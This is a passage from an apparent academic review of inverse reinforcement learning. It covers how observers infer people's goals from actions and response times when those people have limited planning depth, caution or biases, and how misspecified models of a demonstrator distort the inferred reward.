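The bound is too loose for an observer to use it to choose γ. With γ₀ at 0.99 and γ at 0.9, the second term alone is 90 times the largest one-step reward, and no policy can be worth more than 100 times that reward. The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers held out a fifth of the data, tried 20 discount factors and kept the one that best predicted the held-out part. This worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and consistently better than using the true factor of 0.99.

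As the data increased, the best factor first fell sharply and then rose again. An observer who watched a far-sighted expert briefly could therefore conclude that she looks only a few steps ahead, and watching her somewhat longer might strengthen the mistake. Before treating an estimated horizon as a fact about a person, the observer should simulate planners who look all the way ahead, give the method the same amount of data about them, and check what horizon it estimates.

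Xu and colleagues scored their method by counting the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's, but they didn't measure the error in the learned reward. A reward that reproduces the expert's actions only when paired with a shortened planning horizon may be a poor guide for a helper who plans further ahead.

### One reward and several depths

Unlike these horizon methods, SC-AIRL (state-conditional adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) can model a person who looks further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim and colleagues developed it and tested it on recordings of real people.

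SC-AIRL builds on a standard technique called adversarial IRL, or AIRL. A network called the discriminator learns to tell a person's recorded actions from those of a simulated planner, and the reward comes out of that comparison. The planner then learns to earn the reward, which makes its behaviour harder to tell from the person's. Kim and colleagues changed this in two stages:

1. Train several planners on one shared reward, each with its own depth. A planner of depth h counts the reward of the next h steps explicitly and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that.
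2. Freeze the reward and the planners. Then train a router, a small network that looks at the current state and decides how much weight to give each depth.

The predicted behaviour is a weighted mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \sum_{h} p(h \mid s)\; \pi^{h}(a \mid s)$$

Here πʰ is the planner of depth h, and p is the router's weight for that depth. The design follows Keramati and colleagues' idea that people plan a few steps ahead and rely on habit for the rest.

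In the first task, 52 people guided a pedestrian across roads in a simulator, with 30 seconds to reach the other side. The planners looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the second, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every car. Here the planners looked between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. The researchers fitted the methods to each person separately and tested the predictions on held-out maps and traffic scenarios. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the person's.

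| Method | Pedestrian | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL, with no limit on depth | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One depth for everything | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, with weights fixed within each attempt | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL, with weights that depend on the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

SC-AIRL predicted better than every other method that learned a reward. In every training run, it gave each participant's actions a higher probability than standard AIRL did. When the planners controlled the pedestrian, the one from standard AIRL stood still 15.5 percentage points less often than people did. SC-AIRL reduced this gap to 4.9 points.

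In the table, a single depth gave most of the gain on the pedestrian task. Letting the depth vary with the state accounted for about a third of the gain there and about half on the highway. These results are better evidence that planning depth changes with the situation than the comparison with standard AIRL alone, because the method with fixed weights had the same number of parameters. Still, the researchers trained the router directly on people's actions, and a router that can choose among several planners in each state might predict better even if the planners differed in something other than depth.

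Plain imitation predicted better still on both tasks. On the highway, a hand-written rule based on the time left before a collision did better too, also scoring 0.794. An observer who only wanted to predict the next action in these tasks would have no reason to infer a reward or a planning depth, so the case for using SC-AIRL must come from what the observer can learn from the reward and depths it infers.

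### What the reward and the depths mean

The learned reward partly separates what people want from what they do. On the pedestrian task, it favoured moving forward over standing still in all ten situations compared, which differed in the part of the road and the closeness of cars. Participants, however, stood still more often than they moved forward in six of those situations, and the SC-AIRL planner did so in four. A reasonable interpretation is that people wanted to cross but waited because they expected a car.

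But standard AIRL's reward implied the same preference in all ten situations. The two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75 on the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway task. Separate training runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 on the pedestrian task and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway task, so changing the method altered the reward only slightly more than retraining would have. Modelling depth changed the predicted actions much more than it changed the preferences an observer would infer.

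This is partly because the researchers fitted the router after the reward. They gave every depth equal weight while learning the reward, so what the router later learned about a person's depth in each state couldn't correct it. They had tried training the router and reward together on the pedestrian task, but the predictions were worse. The researchers also gave the planners some of the task's goals during training, as a bonus for crossing safely and penalties for collisions, so the method didn't have to infer everything from behaviour.

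Nobody knows these participants' true rewards, so the study can't show whether SC-AIRL's reward is more accurate than the standard one. Kim and colleagues say they don't treat SC-AIRL's reward as an identifiable ground truth, and they don't use it in environments that work differently.

The inferred depths need similar caution. "Depth" here measures how much a simulated planner relied on rewards it had experienced rather than on a learned estimate of what happens after its last explicit step. This could be quite different from the number of steps a person consciously looks ahead. Planners with different depths behave differently in practice because their estimates are imperfect. If the estimates were perfect, the training signal would on average be the same at every depth, and a two-step planner would have no reason to act differently from a ten-step one.

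Kim and colleagues checked their results against questionnaires. People with higher anxiety scores had planning depths that varied less between states, with a correlation of −0.30. This weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for task performance. On the highway, more impulsive drivers shifted more towards deep planning near other cars, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment, but that shift was poorly reproducible between training runs. The corresponding correlation for pedestrians was weaker and not significant.

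The two tasks also gave opposite results near vehicles, where the router favoured deeper planners for drivers and shallower ones for pedestrians. A person who allocates thought well might do either, since danger raises the stakes but also leaves less time to think. SC-AIRL has no penalty for planning depth, so it can't show which response was sensible. The researchers suggest a more direct test, which would put the same person under different amounts of time pressure and check whether the inferred depth changes as it should.

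### Gains in prediction and gains in reward

The table compares each method with its nearest standard alternative. The clearest gains in recovering a reward come from tests with simulated demonstrators. The tests on recordings of real people measured only prediction, which in the colour game meant predicting what a speaker had in mind.

| Method | Limit learned | Main assumption | Data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
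| Learned planner with some known rewards | The whole way of planning | The demonstrator plans the same way in every task | Simulated | Reward: 89.5% of the maximum, against 79.7% for a Boltzmann-rational network |
| Learned planner with no known rewards | The whole way of planning | The demonstrator is close to optimal | Simulated | Reward: 86.4%, against 79.7% |
| Inference budgets, maze | Steps of search | The observer knows the search procedure | Simulated by the same planner | Prediction: 44%, against 20% |
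| Inference budgets, colours | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | Speakers reason in a known way | Real | Prediction: 84.0% against 83.9% by skill, and 82.7% against 83.5% by difficulty |
| Inference budgets, chess | Positions explored | Everyone wants to win | Real | Prediction: 44.2%, against 43.8% |
| Random search budgets | None for individuals; the observer averages over budgets | The observer can list the possible goals | Simulated | Goals: more accurate than Bayesian IRL in many settings |
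| Learned discount factor | Effective horizon, which need not be the demonstrator's | The expert acts optimally | Simulated | Prediction: fewer mismatched actions than with the true factor |
| SC-AIRL | Planning depth in each state | One reward applies at every depth | Real | Prediction: 0.647 against 0.549, and 0.718 against 0.629; no true reward to compare |

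## What does thinking time reveal about goals and the cost of thinking?

Most methods that learn planning limits and rewards together use only people's actions, which reveal little about how hard anyone thought. The driver who parks in the $8 garage may have turned in out of habit or spent twenty seconds comparing it with the car park. In the example with one more look, an agent who took option one might have looked and found nothing better, or not looked at all. Thinking takes time, so an observer can learn more by also recording how long people take to choose.

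### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

To interpret these times, he needs a model of how preferences affect them. For quick choices between two options, psychologists usually use the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about which option is better and chooses once the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, use a version in which the evidence x starts at zero and changes by

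$$dx = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW, \qquad \mu = m\,(u_a - u_b)$$

The drift μ is the average rate at which evidence builds up. It depends on the difference between the utilities of options a and b and on the person's sensitivity m to that difference. The last term, σ dW, is random noise. The person takes option a when x reaches θ and option b when it reaches −θ. Standard results give the probability of choosing a and the mean decision time:

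$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2\theta\mu/\sigma^2)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\theta}{\mu}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\theta\mu}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The mean thinking time is longest when the options are equally good, because the drift is then zero and the evidence reaches a threshold only through noise.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that the model reduces to the logit model if the observer ignores time. The logit model is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options, here with a rationality parameter of 2θm/σ². A person can therefore have a high rationality parameter because she is cautious (high θ) or because she is sensitive to differences in value (high m).

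Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, give the example of Anne and Bob, who would both rather have $40 in two weeks than $25 today. Anne answers in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. If strength of preference is the only difference between them, Anne probably finds the $40 more attractive than Bob does, so she is more patient. But Bob could also have taken longer because he is more cautious. The table shows what would happen if they answered the question many times, with σ set to 1.

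| | Drift | Threshold | Takes the $40 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | 1 | 1 | 88% | 1 |
| Bob, if his preference is weaker | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 1.2 times Anne's |
| Bob, if he is more cautious | 1 | 2 | 98% | 2.5 times Anne's |
| Bob, if both are true | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 4 times Anne's |

If both are true, Bob chooses exactly as Anne does, and only his speed distinguishes him from her. An observer who sees both choices and times can work out the drift and the threshold separately, because the choices depend on their product and the times also depend on their ratio. The table also shows a limit of the inference about patience. Even if Bob had no preference, he would take only about 1.3 times as long as Anne on average, unless he was also more cautious.

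### Recovering preferences from response times

Konovalov and Krajbich tested how well such inferences work with data from 171 people, who chose between gambles, between money now and money later, or between fair and selfish ways to share money. In one experiment, 61 people all first decided whether to accept a coin toss that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. A person who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent. The 44 people who declined presumably weigh losses more heavily than that, but their answers don't show how much more. Their response times helped to rank them. People who took longer to decline tended to have weights closer to 1.6, as estimated from all 30 of their choices (a rank correlation of 0.43).

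An observer can estimate preferences even without seeing any choices. Suppose Anne and Bob each take 5 seconds to answer the original question, but the observer doesn't hear their answers. He then raises the later payment to $50. If Bob now answers faster and Anne more slowly, the change made Bob's decision easier and Anne's harder, so Bob must have been leaning towards waiting and Anne towards taking the $25.

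With real data, the researchers used the slowest tenth of each person's choices, because very slow choices happen almost only near indifference, while quick ones can happen at any strength of preference. For each slow choice, they calculated the preference that would make the person indifferent, then averaged these values for each person. Across four measures of preference, the averages correlated at 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates from the same people's choices. Fitting the drift-diffusion model to the response times alone gave correlations of 0.36 to 0.57.

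The best of these correlations accounts for only half the variation between people, so response times are a poor substitute for a good record of choices. They are more useful when the choices are uninformative. On questions where most people gave the same answer, response times could still be used to rank the people who gave it, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.84. They also help identify choices that an observer shouldn't trust. When people faced the same gamble twice, the choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.40 seconds for the ones they repeated.

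### When the more frequent choice isn't the preferred one

The driver could use the car park on 60% of mornings and still prefer the garage. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain that inferring her preference from how often she chooses each option requires an assumption about the noise in her choices. They suppose that the difference in value between two options fluctuates, that a person takes whichever is better at the moment, and that the person's underlying preference is the average difference. That average could favour the garage if she favours the car park slightly on most mornings and the garage strongly on the rest.

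In one example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20, and her attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but on some occasions she likes the gamble so much that its average value to her is slightly higher than that of the sure payment. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly infer that she prefers the sure payment on average.

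Response times can prevent this mistake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a larger difference at the moment of choice leads to a faster decision, and nothing about the shape of the noise. They prove that a person who chooses x with probability p, and otherwise y, must like x at least as much as y on average if

$$F_y(t) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

Here F_x(t) is the share of her choices of x that she makes within time t, and F_y(t) is the same for y. The condition requires that, for every t, she chooses x within time t at least as often as she chooses y within time t. If she strongly preferred y on some occasions, she would choose it quickly on those occasions and break the condition. For the driver, p/(1 − p) is 1.5, so if she makes 30% of her car-park choices within two seconds, she must make at most 45% of her garage choices in that time for the condition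 to hold.

The condition can never identify the less frequent choice as the preferred one, because for very long times it requires p to be at least one half. An observer can use it to tell when to trust the more frequent choice. In the example with the gamble, the fastest fifth of the person's choices would all be for the gamble, so the condition fails and the observer draws no conclusion instead of a wrong one. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) shows that both options take equally long on average in the drift-diffusion model with fixed, symmetric thresholds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their condition identifies every preference correctly in data from that model.

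An observer who assumes symmetric noise can also predict choices he has never seen. If someone chooses z over x slowly and z over y quickly, x must be closer in value to z, so she prefers x to y. Because her times vary, he should compare them at a percentile that depends on how often she chooses z. If she chooses z with probability p, that percentile is (1 − p)/p. For example, if she chooses z 80% of the time, he should use the 25th percentile of her times for choosing z.

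### How people interpret each other's hesitation

People make similar inferences about each other. Gates and colleagues modelled an observer who uses Bayes' rule to run the drift-diffusion model backwards:

$$p(u_a, u_b \mid a, t) \;\propto\; p(u_a)\,p(u_b)\; p_{\text{DDM}}(a, t \mid u_a - u_b)$$

The last factor is the probability that a person with these utilities would choose option a after time t. In the first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds, and rated how strongly that person preferred the chosen item. Each extra second lowered the rating by 2.9 points on a scale of 0 to 50. About one participant in ten ignored the time and always gave the maximum rating.

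The second experiment tested predictions about an unseen choice. A person took A over B after 3 seconds and A over C after 9 seconds, and 478 participants predicted whether the person would choose B or C. Only the times help here, and they suggest that C is closer to A in value. Participants leaned towards C by 8 points, on a scale where 0 meant that B and C were equally likely and 50 meant that C was very likely. When the person had instead taken B quickly and C slowly, each over A, participants leaned towards B by 14.5 points. The model predicts leanings of equal size, so it doesn't capture what makes the inference easier when the person has chosen both items.

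Three further experiments, with about 480 people each, described the person as either cautious or careless. Someone cautious has a higher threshold, so for a given response time the observer should infer a larger drift and so a stronger preference. Participants inferred stronger preferences for the cautious person in all three experiments. The model also predicts that speed should matter more when the person is cautious, since a careless person may choose quickly without caring which item she gets. The evidence for this was weak, with a significant effect in only one of the three experiments (p = 0.04).

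Gates and colleagues compared the pattern of the model's predictions with the pattern of people's answers and didn't report an overall measure of fit. A different model of how evidence accumulates fitted the first two experiments equally well and fitted answers about the videos of cautious and careless people better. The results therefore show that people treat hesitation as a sign of a close choice, but not that their intuitive theory is the drift-diffusion model.

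### Reconstructing someone's thoughts from a pause

When someone is solving a puzzle, an observer already knows her goal, so her pauses reveal something about her thinking. Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues studied this in *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation* using Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a six-by-six grid until a red car can leave.

Their model of an observer contains a solver that works backwards from the exit. If other cars block the red one, the solver estimates how hard each would be to clear, tends to start with the easiest, and treats each blockage as a new problem to solve in the same way. The number of moves it considers, n, predicts how long a person would have to think. In the version that infers daydreaming, the pause is

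$$\text{pause} = n\,\tau + d$$

where τ is the time spent thinking about each move, 1.8 seconds on average, and d is the length of any daydream. If a puzzle takes ten considered moves, a focused solver should need about 18 seconds, so a 30-second pause leaves about 12 seconds to explain.

In the first experiment, 120 people watched videos in which a puzzle stayed still for between 2.5 and 60 seconds before the solution played. They judged how much of the pause a character called Alex had spent daydreaming. In the second experiment, Alex had solved the puzzles before, and another 120 people judged how much of the solution he remembered. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average judgements across 36 videos.

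| Model of the observer | Daydreaming | Remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Expects Alex to think efficiently | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Expects Alex to search through positions without preferring easier ones | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Counts the moves in the solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

People evidently consider how much thinking a puzzle needs, not just how many moves its solution has. It is less clear that they expect efficient thinking, because the less efficient solver also differs in searching forwards from the current position. A backward solver that picked blockages at random might have done better. The study also measures only what observers expect. Alex was fictional and the researchers set the pauses, so nobody could check whether the participants' judgements were accurate.

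Berke and Julian Jara-Ettinger introduced this approach in *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning*, where participants judged why an agent had paused. *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* extends it to six experiments, some of them about what a person is thinking about and how fast she reasons. It reports that people estimate a problem's difficulty by thinking it through themselves, but that this doesn't bias their conclusions about others.

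A pause can also help reveal a goal when some goals take more planning than others. Suppose the woman on the grid pauses for more than five seconds before her first step. If people heading to the café pause that long 60% of the time, to trace where the gap leads, and people heading to the bank do so only 10% of the time, her pause raises the probability that she is going to the café from 50% to 86%.

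### Bounding the cost of thinking from when someone stops

A person's threshold also reflects how she weighs time against accuracy. Suppose she knows how much better one option is than the other, by an amount D, but not which one it is. Each unit of time costs her c, and she sets the threshold θ to get the best average result. Maximising D·P(correct) − c·E[T] gives

$$c = \frac{D\,(\mu/\sigma)^2}{\sinh(2k)+2k}, \qquad k = \frac{\theta\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

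If Bob has the weaker preference and the higher threshold, and he and Anne are equally sensitive to differences in value, his time must cost him an eighth as much as hers, because he spends four times as long as she does on a choice that matters half as much to him.

This conclusion depends on Bob setting his threshold well, and people often don't. Lieder and Griffiths report that people tend to gather more evidence than a reward-maximising threshold requires. In experiments described by Gates and colleagues, people had limited time and earned money for each choice. They lingered over close choices that hardly mattered, and earned more when the researchers imposed a cutoff. An observer who assumed they had stopped at the best moment would underestimate the cost of their time.

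Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound costs without assuming a drift-diffusion model. They consider an agent who gathers evidence and decides when to stop, in several environments where a wrong answer has different costs. The observer sees the true state of the world and the agent's final action, but not the evidence. Stated informally, he looks for costs s that satisfy

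$$J(g_m, s_m) \;\le\; J(g_n, s_m) \quad \text{for all } m, n$$

where g_m is the agent's strategy in environment m and J is the expected total cost of gathering evidence and then stopping. In each environment, her own strategy must do at least as well as the strategies she uses in the others. If no costs satisfy these inequalities, she isn't stopping optimally. Otherwise, every set of costs that does is a possible explanation.

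By timing the driver, an observer can use such inequalities to work out what thinking costs her in money per second. Suppose she reads a display to find out which of two parking places is cheaper, and the observer knows how much money is at stake each day.

| Saving if she picks the cheaper place | Time spent reading | Picks the cheaper place |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 seconds | 70% |
| $5 | 4 seconds | 80% |
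| $10 | 8 seconds | 90% |

If she read as carefully on $2 days as on $10 days, she would save another 2 × 0.2 = $0.40 on average, so the extra effort must cost her at least that much. If she read as little on $10 days as on $2 days, she would lose 10 × 0.2 = $2 on average, so the effort costs her at most $2. If every second costs the same, the six extra seconds of reading cost her between 7 and 33 cents each. Including the $5 days narrows the range to between 12.5 and 25 cents. If she had instead read for eight seconds on $2 days and two seconds on $10 days, with the accuracies swapped, no cost per second would fit her choices.

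*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains why an observer can treat an agent's whole sequence of observations as a single observation. The agent's strategy affects how many observations she makes but not what each is likely to show her, so Caplin and Dean's two conditions for rational inattention also apply here. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy report estimating the costs of wrong answers with up to 95% accuracy in one type of problem. They suggest using the method to study, for example, how people respond to online advertisements, and cite Hoiles and colleagues, who used IRL to study engagement on YouTube.

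Passing this test, like passing Caplin and Dean's, is only weak evidence that the agent allocates her thinking time well. In this case, that is because the inequalities compare her only with herself. A driver who reads for too long every day can pass, and the observer will then underestimate her cost of reading.

### Other reasons for a pause

The main objection to all these methods is that people pause for many reasons. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, want to use response times to train AI systems on human preferences, but warn that such signals are "often noisy and confounded". An observer can do little to distinguish these reasons from a single pause, but can separate some of them with repeated choices and a few other measurements.

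| Reason for long pauses | What repeated choices would show | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The options are close in value | Long pauses for some pairs only, with choices that often change | Whether she speeds up when one option improves |
| Caution | Long pauses for most pairs, with unusually consistent choices | Whether she speeds up when slow answers lose her money |
| Distraction | Long pauses at random, whatever the pair | Whether her eyes leave the options |
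| Slow movement | A similar delay on every choice, even obvious ones | How long she takes to press a button when there is nothing to decide |
| Complicated options | Long pauses for options with many details, even when one is clearly better | Clicks that reveal which details she inspects |

Gaze can be ambiguous evidence of preference. Gates and colleagues note that people look longer at options they prefer, but also that making people look longer at an appealing option makes them more likely to choose it. A long look at the chosen item could therefore mean that the person already liked it, or that they chose it partly because they happened to look at it. Very quick choices are ambiguous too, because a person who tends to take the item on the right will choose it quickly without any strong preference. An observer can detect this habit by swapping the items' positions.

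Konovalov and Krajbich's participants took only one to three seconds per choice on average, and the researchers caution that slower decisions may work differently. Someone who takes a minute to choose a route may be nearly indifferent between two routes, or may be working carefully through a difficult plan. She would be quite likely to choose differently next time if she was nearly indifferent, but if she was working through a plan, she would probably choose the same route again, and faster.

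## What happens when the observer assumes the wrong limits?

Every method of inferring goals, whether from actions or from pauses, relies on a model of how the demonstrator plans, and no model of a real person is exactly right. Misspecification is the mismatch between the planner the observer assumes and the one that produced the behaviour. The harm depends on the kind of mismatch, and an incorrect detailed model of someone's limits can be worse than the crude assumption that they make random errors.

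### The same bias can inform or mislead

Suppose a woman can buy lunch at a nearby stall or a distant shop. The observer knows that the shop is worth 4 points to her, and thinks the stall is equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 3. If she plans perfectly, she goes to the shop in all three cases, so he learns nothing about the stall's value to her. But suppose she looks too few steps ahead to take the shop into account. She then stops at the stall if it is worth anything to her, and otherwise walks on until she comes across the shop. Her choice now depends on the stall's value, so an observer who knows how she plans can learn about that value from her choice.

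The table shows the probability each of two observers assigns to the stall's true value after seeing her choice. The first knows she is short-sighted and allows a 5% chance of a slip. The second uses the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 2.

| True value of the stall | What she does | Observer who knows she is short-sighted | Observer who assumes random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Walks on to the shop | 90% | 35% |
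| 1 | Stops at the stall | 49% | 2% |
| 3 | Stops at the stall | 49% | 98% |

Both observers started at 33%. The second concludes that anyone who stops at the stall must like it almost as much as the shop, which is badly wrong when the stall is worth 1. Each observer's log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability he gives to the truth, averaged over the three cases, so lower is better. The first observer scores 0.51 and the second 1.66, while someone who ignored her choice would score 1.10.

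*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used this measure to study eight kinds of bias, producing each one by altering part of Bellman's equation.

| Part of the equation | Resulting biases |
|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Random error of the Boltzmann kind |
| The chance of each next state | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| The size of each reward | Loss aversion, with large gains and losses compressed |
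| Adding rewards up over time | Caring mostly about the best moment |
| Discounting | Discounting too steeply; counting only a fixed number of steps; hyperbolic discounting |

The study simulated demonstrators in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible rewards, and calculated the exact posterior after up to 30 steps of behaviour. When the observer knew the bias and its strength, every bias except loss aversion could make behaviour more informative than optimal behaviour. Optimism helped most. The illusion of control came second, but at a reversed setting, where the demonstrator believes outcomes are more random than they are.

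This shows only that some strength of each bias helps, because the comparison used the best of many strengths tried for each kind. Real people's biases may be stronger or weaker than these.

A similar effect appeared in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the observer had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. The table shows the log loss of Bayesian inference and how well a car drove when it optimised a reward estimated by a second algorithm.

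| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability for the true reward | Normalised return from the estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.856 |

The driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between the two other cars whatever her reward was, so the observer could only guess at it. Drivers who looked fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. The last column shows a much smaller difference than the log loss does, presumably because rewards that lead to the same good driving are nearly interchangeable in that scene, though they might not be in another.

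Chan and colleagues then gave the observer the wrong model of the demonstrators. When he treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, assuming their errors were random, his inferences could be worse than if he had ignored their behaviour. He often did better than he did with the Boltzmann model if he assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and planning only a fixed number of steps ahead, also did less harm than assuming random errors.

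In all these cases, the limits the observer assumed were close to the true ones. Reversing the lunch example shows that a detailed model of the wrong kind can do worse than the noise model. Suppose the woman plans perfectly and walks to the shop, but the observer assumes that she is short-sighted. He becomes 90% sure that the stall is worth nothing to her, even if it is worth 3. His average log loss is 2.06, compared with 1.10 for the observer who assumes random error and so learns almost nothing.

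All of Chan and colleagues' demonstrators were simulated, because researchers can't look up a real person's reward to check an inference against it.

### How accurate does the model need to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an observer with a nearly correct model of a person can still infer a badly wrong reward when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a demonstrator who differs from the model as little as you like and would be most likely to take exactly those actions, but whose reward is far from the one the observer infers. However, this demonstrator deviates from the model only at the recorded actions, which would be an unlikely coincidence in a real person.

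They also prove a more hopeful result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

The left side of the bound is the average squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters. On the right side, the KL divergence D measures how far the assumed behaviour π̃ is from the real behaviour π*, averaged over the states the agent visits. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the observer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the error the bound allows.

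The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change. When a Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 1 chooses between two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the better one. If the possible rewards keep p below 75%, c is 0.19 and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of 0.33 in the difference between the options' values. If p can reach 99%, c is 0.0099 and the same divergence allows an error of 1.42. The guarantee is weakest for people who almost always do the same thing. The researchers also give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

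In simulations, errors in the inferred reward shrank as the observer's model of human behaviour improved. The researchers also tested this on real behaviour in the game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer only the position of the landing pad. They recorded 10 people playing and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer's model mixed near-optimal play with the imitation network. As the network's share rose, the inferred position became more accurate, and there was no sign that a small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

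This is weak evidence about real models of people, because a psychologist's model of a person is rarely a watered-down version of the correct one. Here the demonstrator was the imitation network itself, so the last model in the series was exactly right and the error had to disappear by that point.

### Which errors leave the reward usable?

An observer who wants to help somebody may only need a reward that recommends the right actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out when an observer with unlimited data can infer such a reward despite having the wrong model of the demonstrator. The Boltzmann-rational model is good enough if, in every state, the demonstrator takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. A driver who uses the best of four car parks on 40% of days and each of the others on 20% would meet this condition,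 even though the model wrongly assumes that her errors become rarer as the stakes rise. An observer who assumes optimal planning has this guarantee only if the assumption is exactly right.

The limits that matter most for goal inference tend to break the condition. Someone who usually overlooks a gap in a wall, or who stops thinking whenever she meets a large loss, takes the wrong first step more often than the right one. The noise model is therefore reliable when errors are scattered around the best action, but not when the agent regularly misses a good option.

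The observer may also need to know how the agent ranks the plans below her best one, perhaps because the best one may be unavailable. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, he is still guaranteed to infer this ranking correctly if he is wrong about β, but not if he makes any other mistake. Neither guarantee holds if he is wrong about how she discounts future rewards or what her actions lead to.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a very wrong reward. Skalse and Abate had presumed in the earlier paper that the reward would be only slightly wrong. On a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all behaviour identically and 1 is the maximum, an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor can lead to an error of at least 0.5. The same is true of a small mistake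 about what actions lead to.

Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.90 but the observer assumes 0.91. He can assign any number Φ to each place, then adjust the reward he infers by adding 0.91Φ for arriving there and subtracting Φ for leaving. With his discount factor, these adjustments cancel out along every route, so they don't change the behaviour he predicts. But 0.01Φ is left over at each step when the agent's own discount factor is used. If Φ is 1,000 at a street corner, the inferred reward could make each visit there worth 10 extra points.

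An algorithm that preferred small rewards wouldn't choose such a reward, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of these cases. But they also object to Hong and colleagues' assumption that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false. Their other objection is to Hong and colleagues' measure of error. If every reward in a task is tiny, a reward and its exact opposite are close together in this measure, even though the two lead to opposite actions.

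The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues bound the average error under assumptions that exclude the worst cases, while Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can guarantee without those assumptions.

### A bound that allows impossible losses

A construal is a mistake about what actions lead to, so we might hope for a formula that says how much an observer loses by ignoring it. Rane and colleagues take one from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*:

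$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d, \qquad d = \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|T(s'\mid s,a) - \tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

Here T is the true rule for what each action leads to, T̃ is the rule as the demonstrator pictures it, and d is the largest difference between them. Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk of ignoring construals grows rapidly with the largest reward, the discount factor and d.

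The formula can't support this conclusion, because an upper bound only limits how large the loss can be, and the loss could still be zero. Here the bound is also often too loose to limit the loss. Someone who pictures a gap as solid expects to stay where she is when she would really walk through, so d is 2, the highest possible value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 180. But the total value of any behaviour lies between −10 and 10, so nobody can lose more than 20.

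| Discount factor | Loss the bound allows when d is 2 | Largest possible loss | The bound says something only if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 19,800 | 200 | 0.02 |

The distance d also depends only on the worst-perceived transition, so a gap on the far side of town that she would never use makes d equal to 2, just as the gap in front of her does.

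Viano and colleagues call their bound tight and construct an example in which the loss is γ/(1 − γ) times d. When γ is 0.9 and d is 2, the loss is 18, which is a tenth of the bound but close to the largest loss possible. Their expert, however, acts in an environment that works differently from the observer's, as when one car learns from recordings of another with different technical characteristics. The woman at the wall acts in the same environment as the observer but plans with a mistaken idea of how it works.

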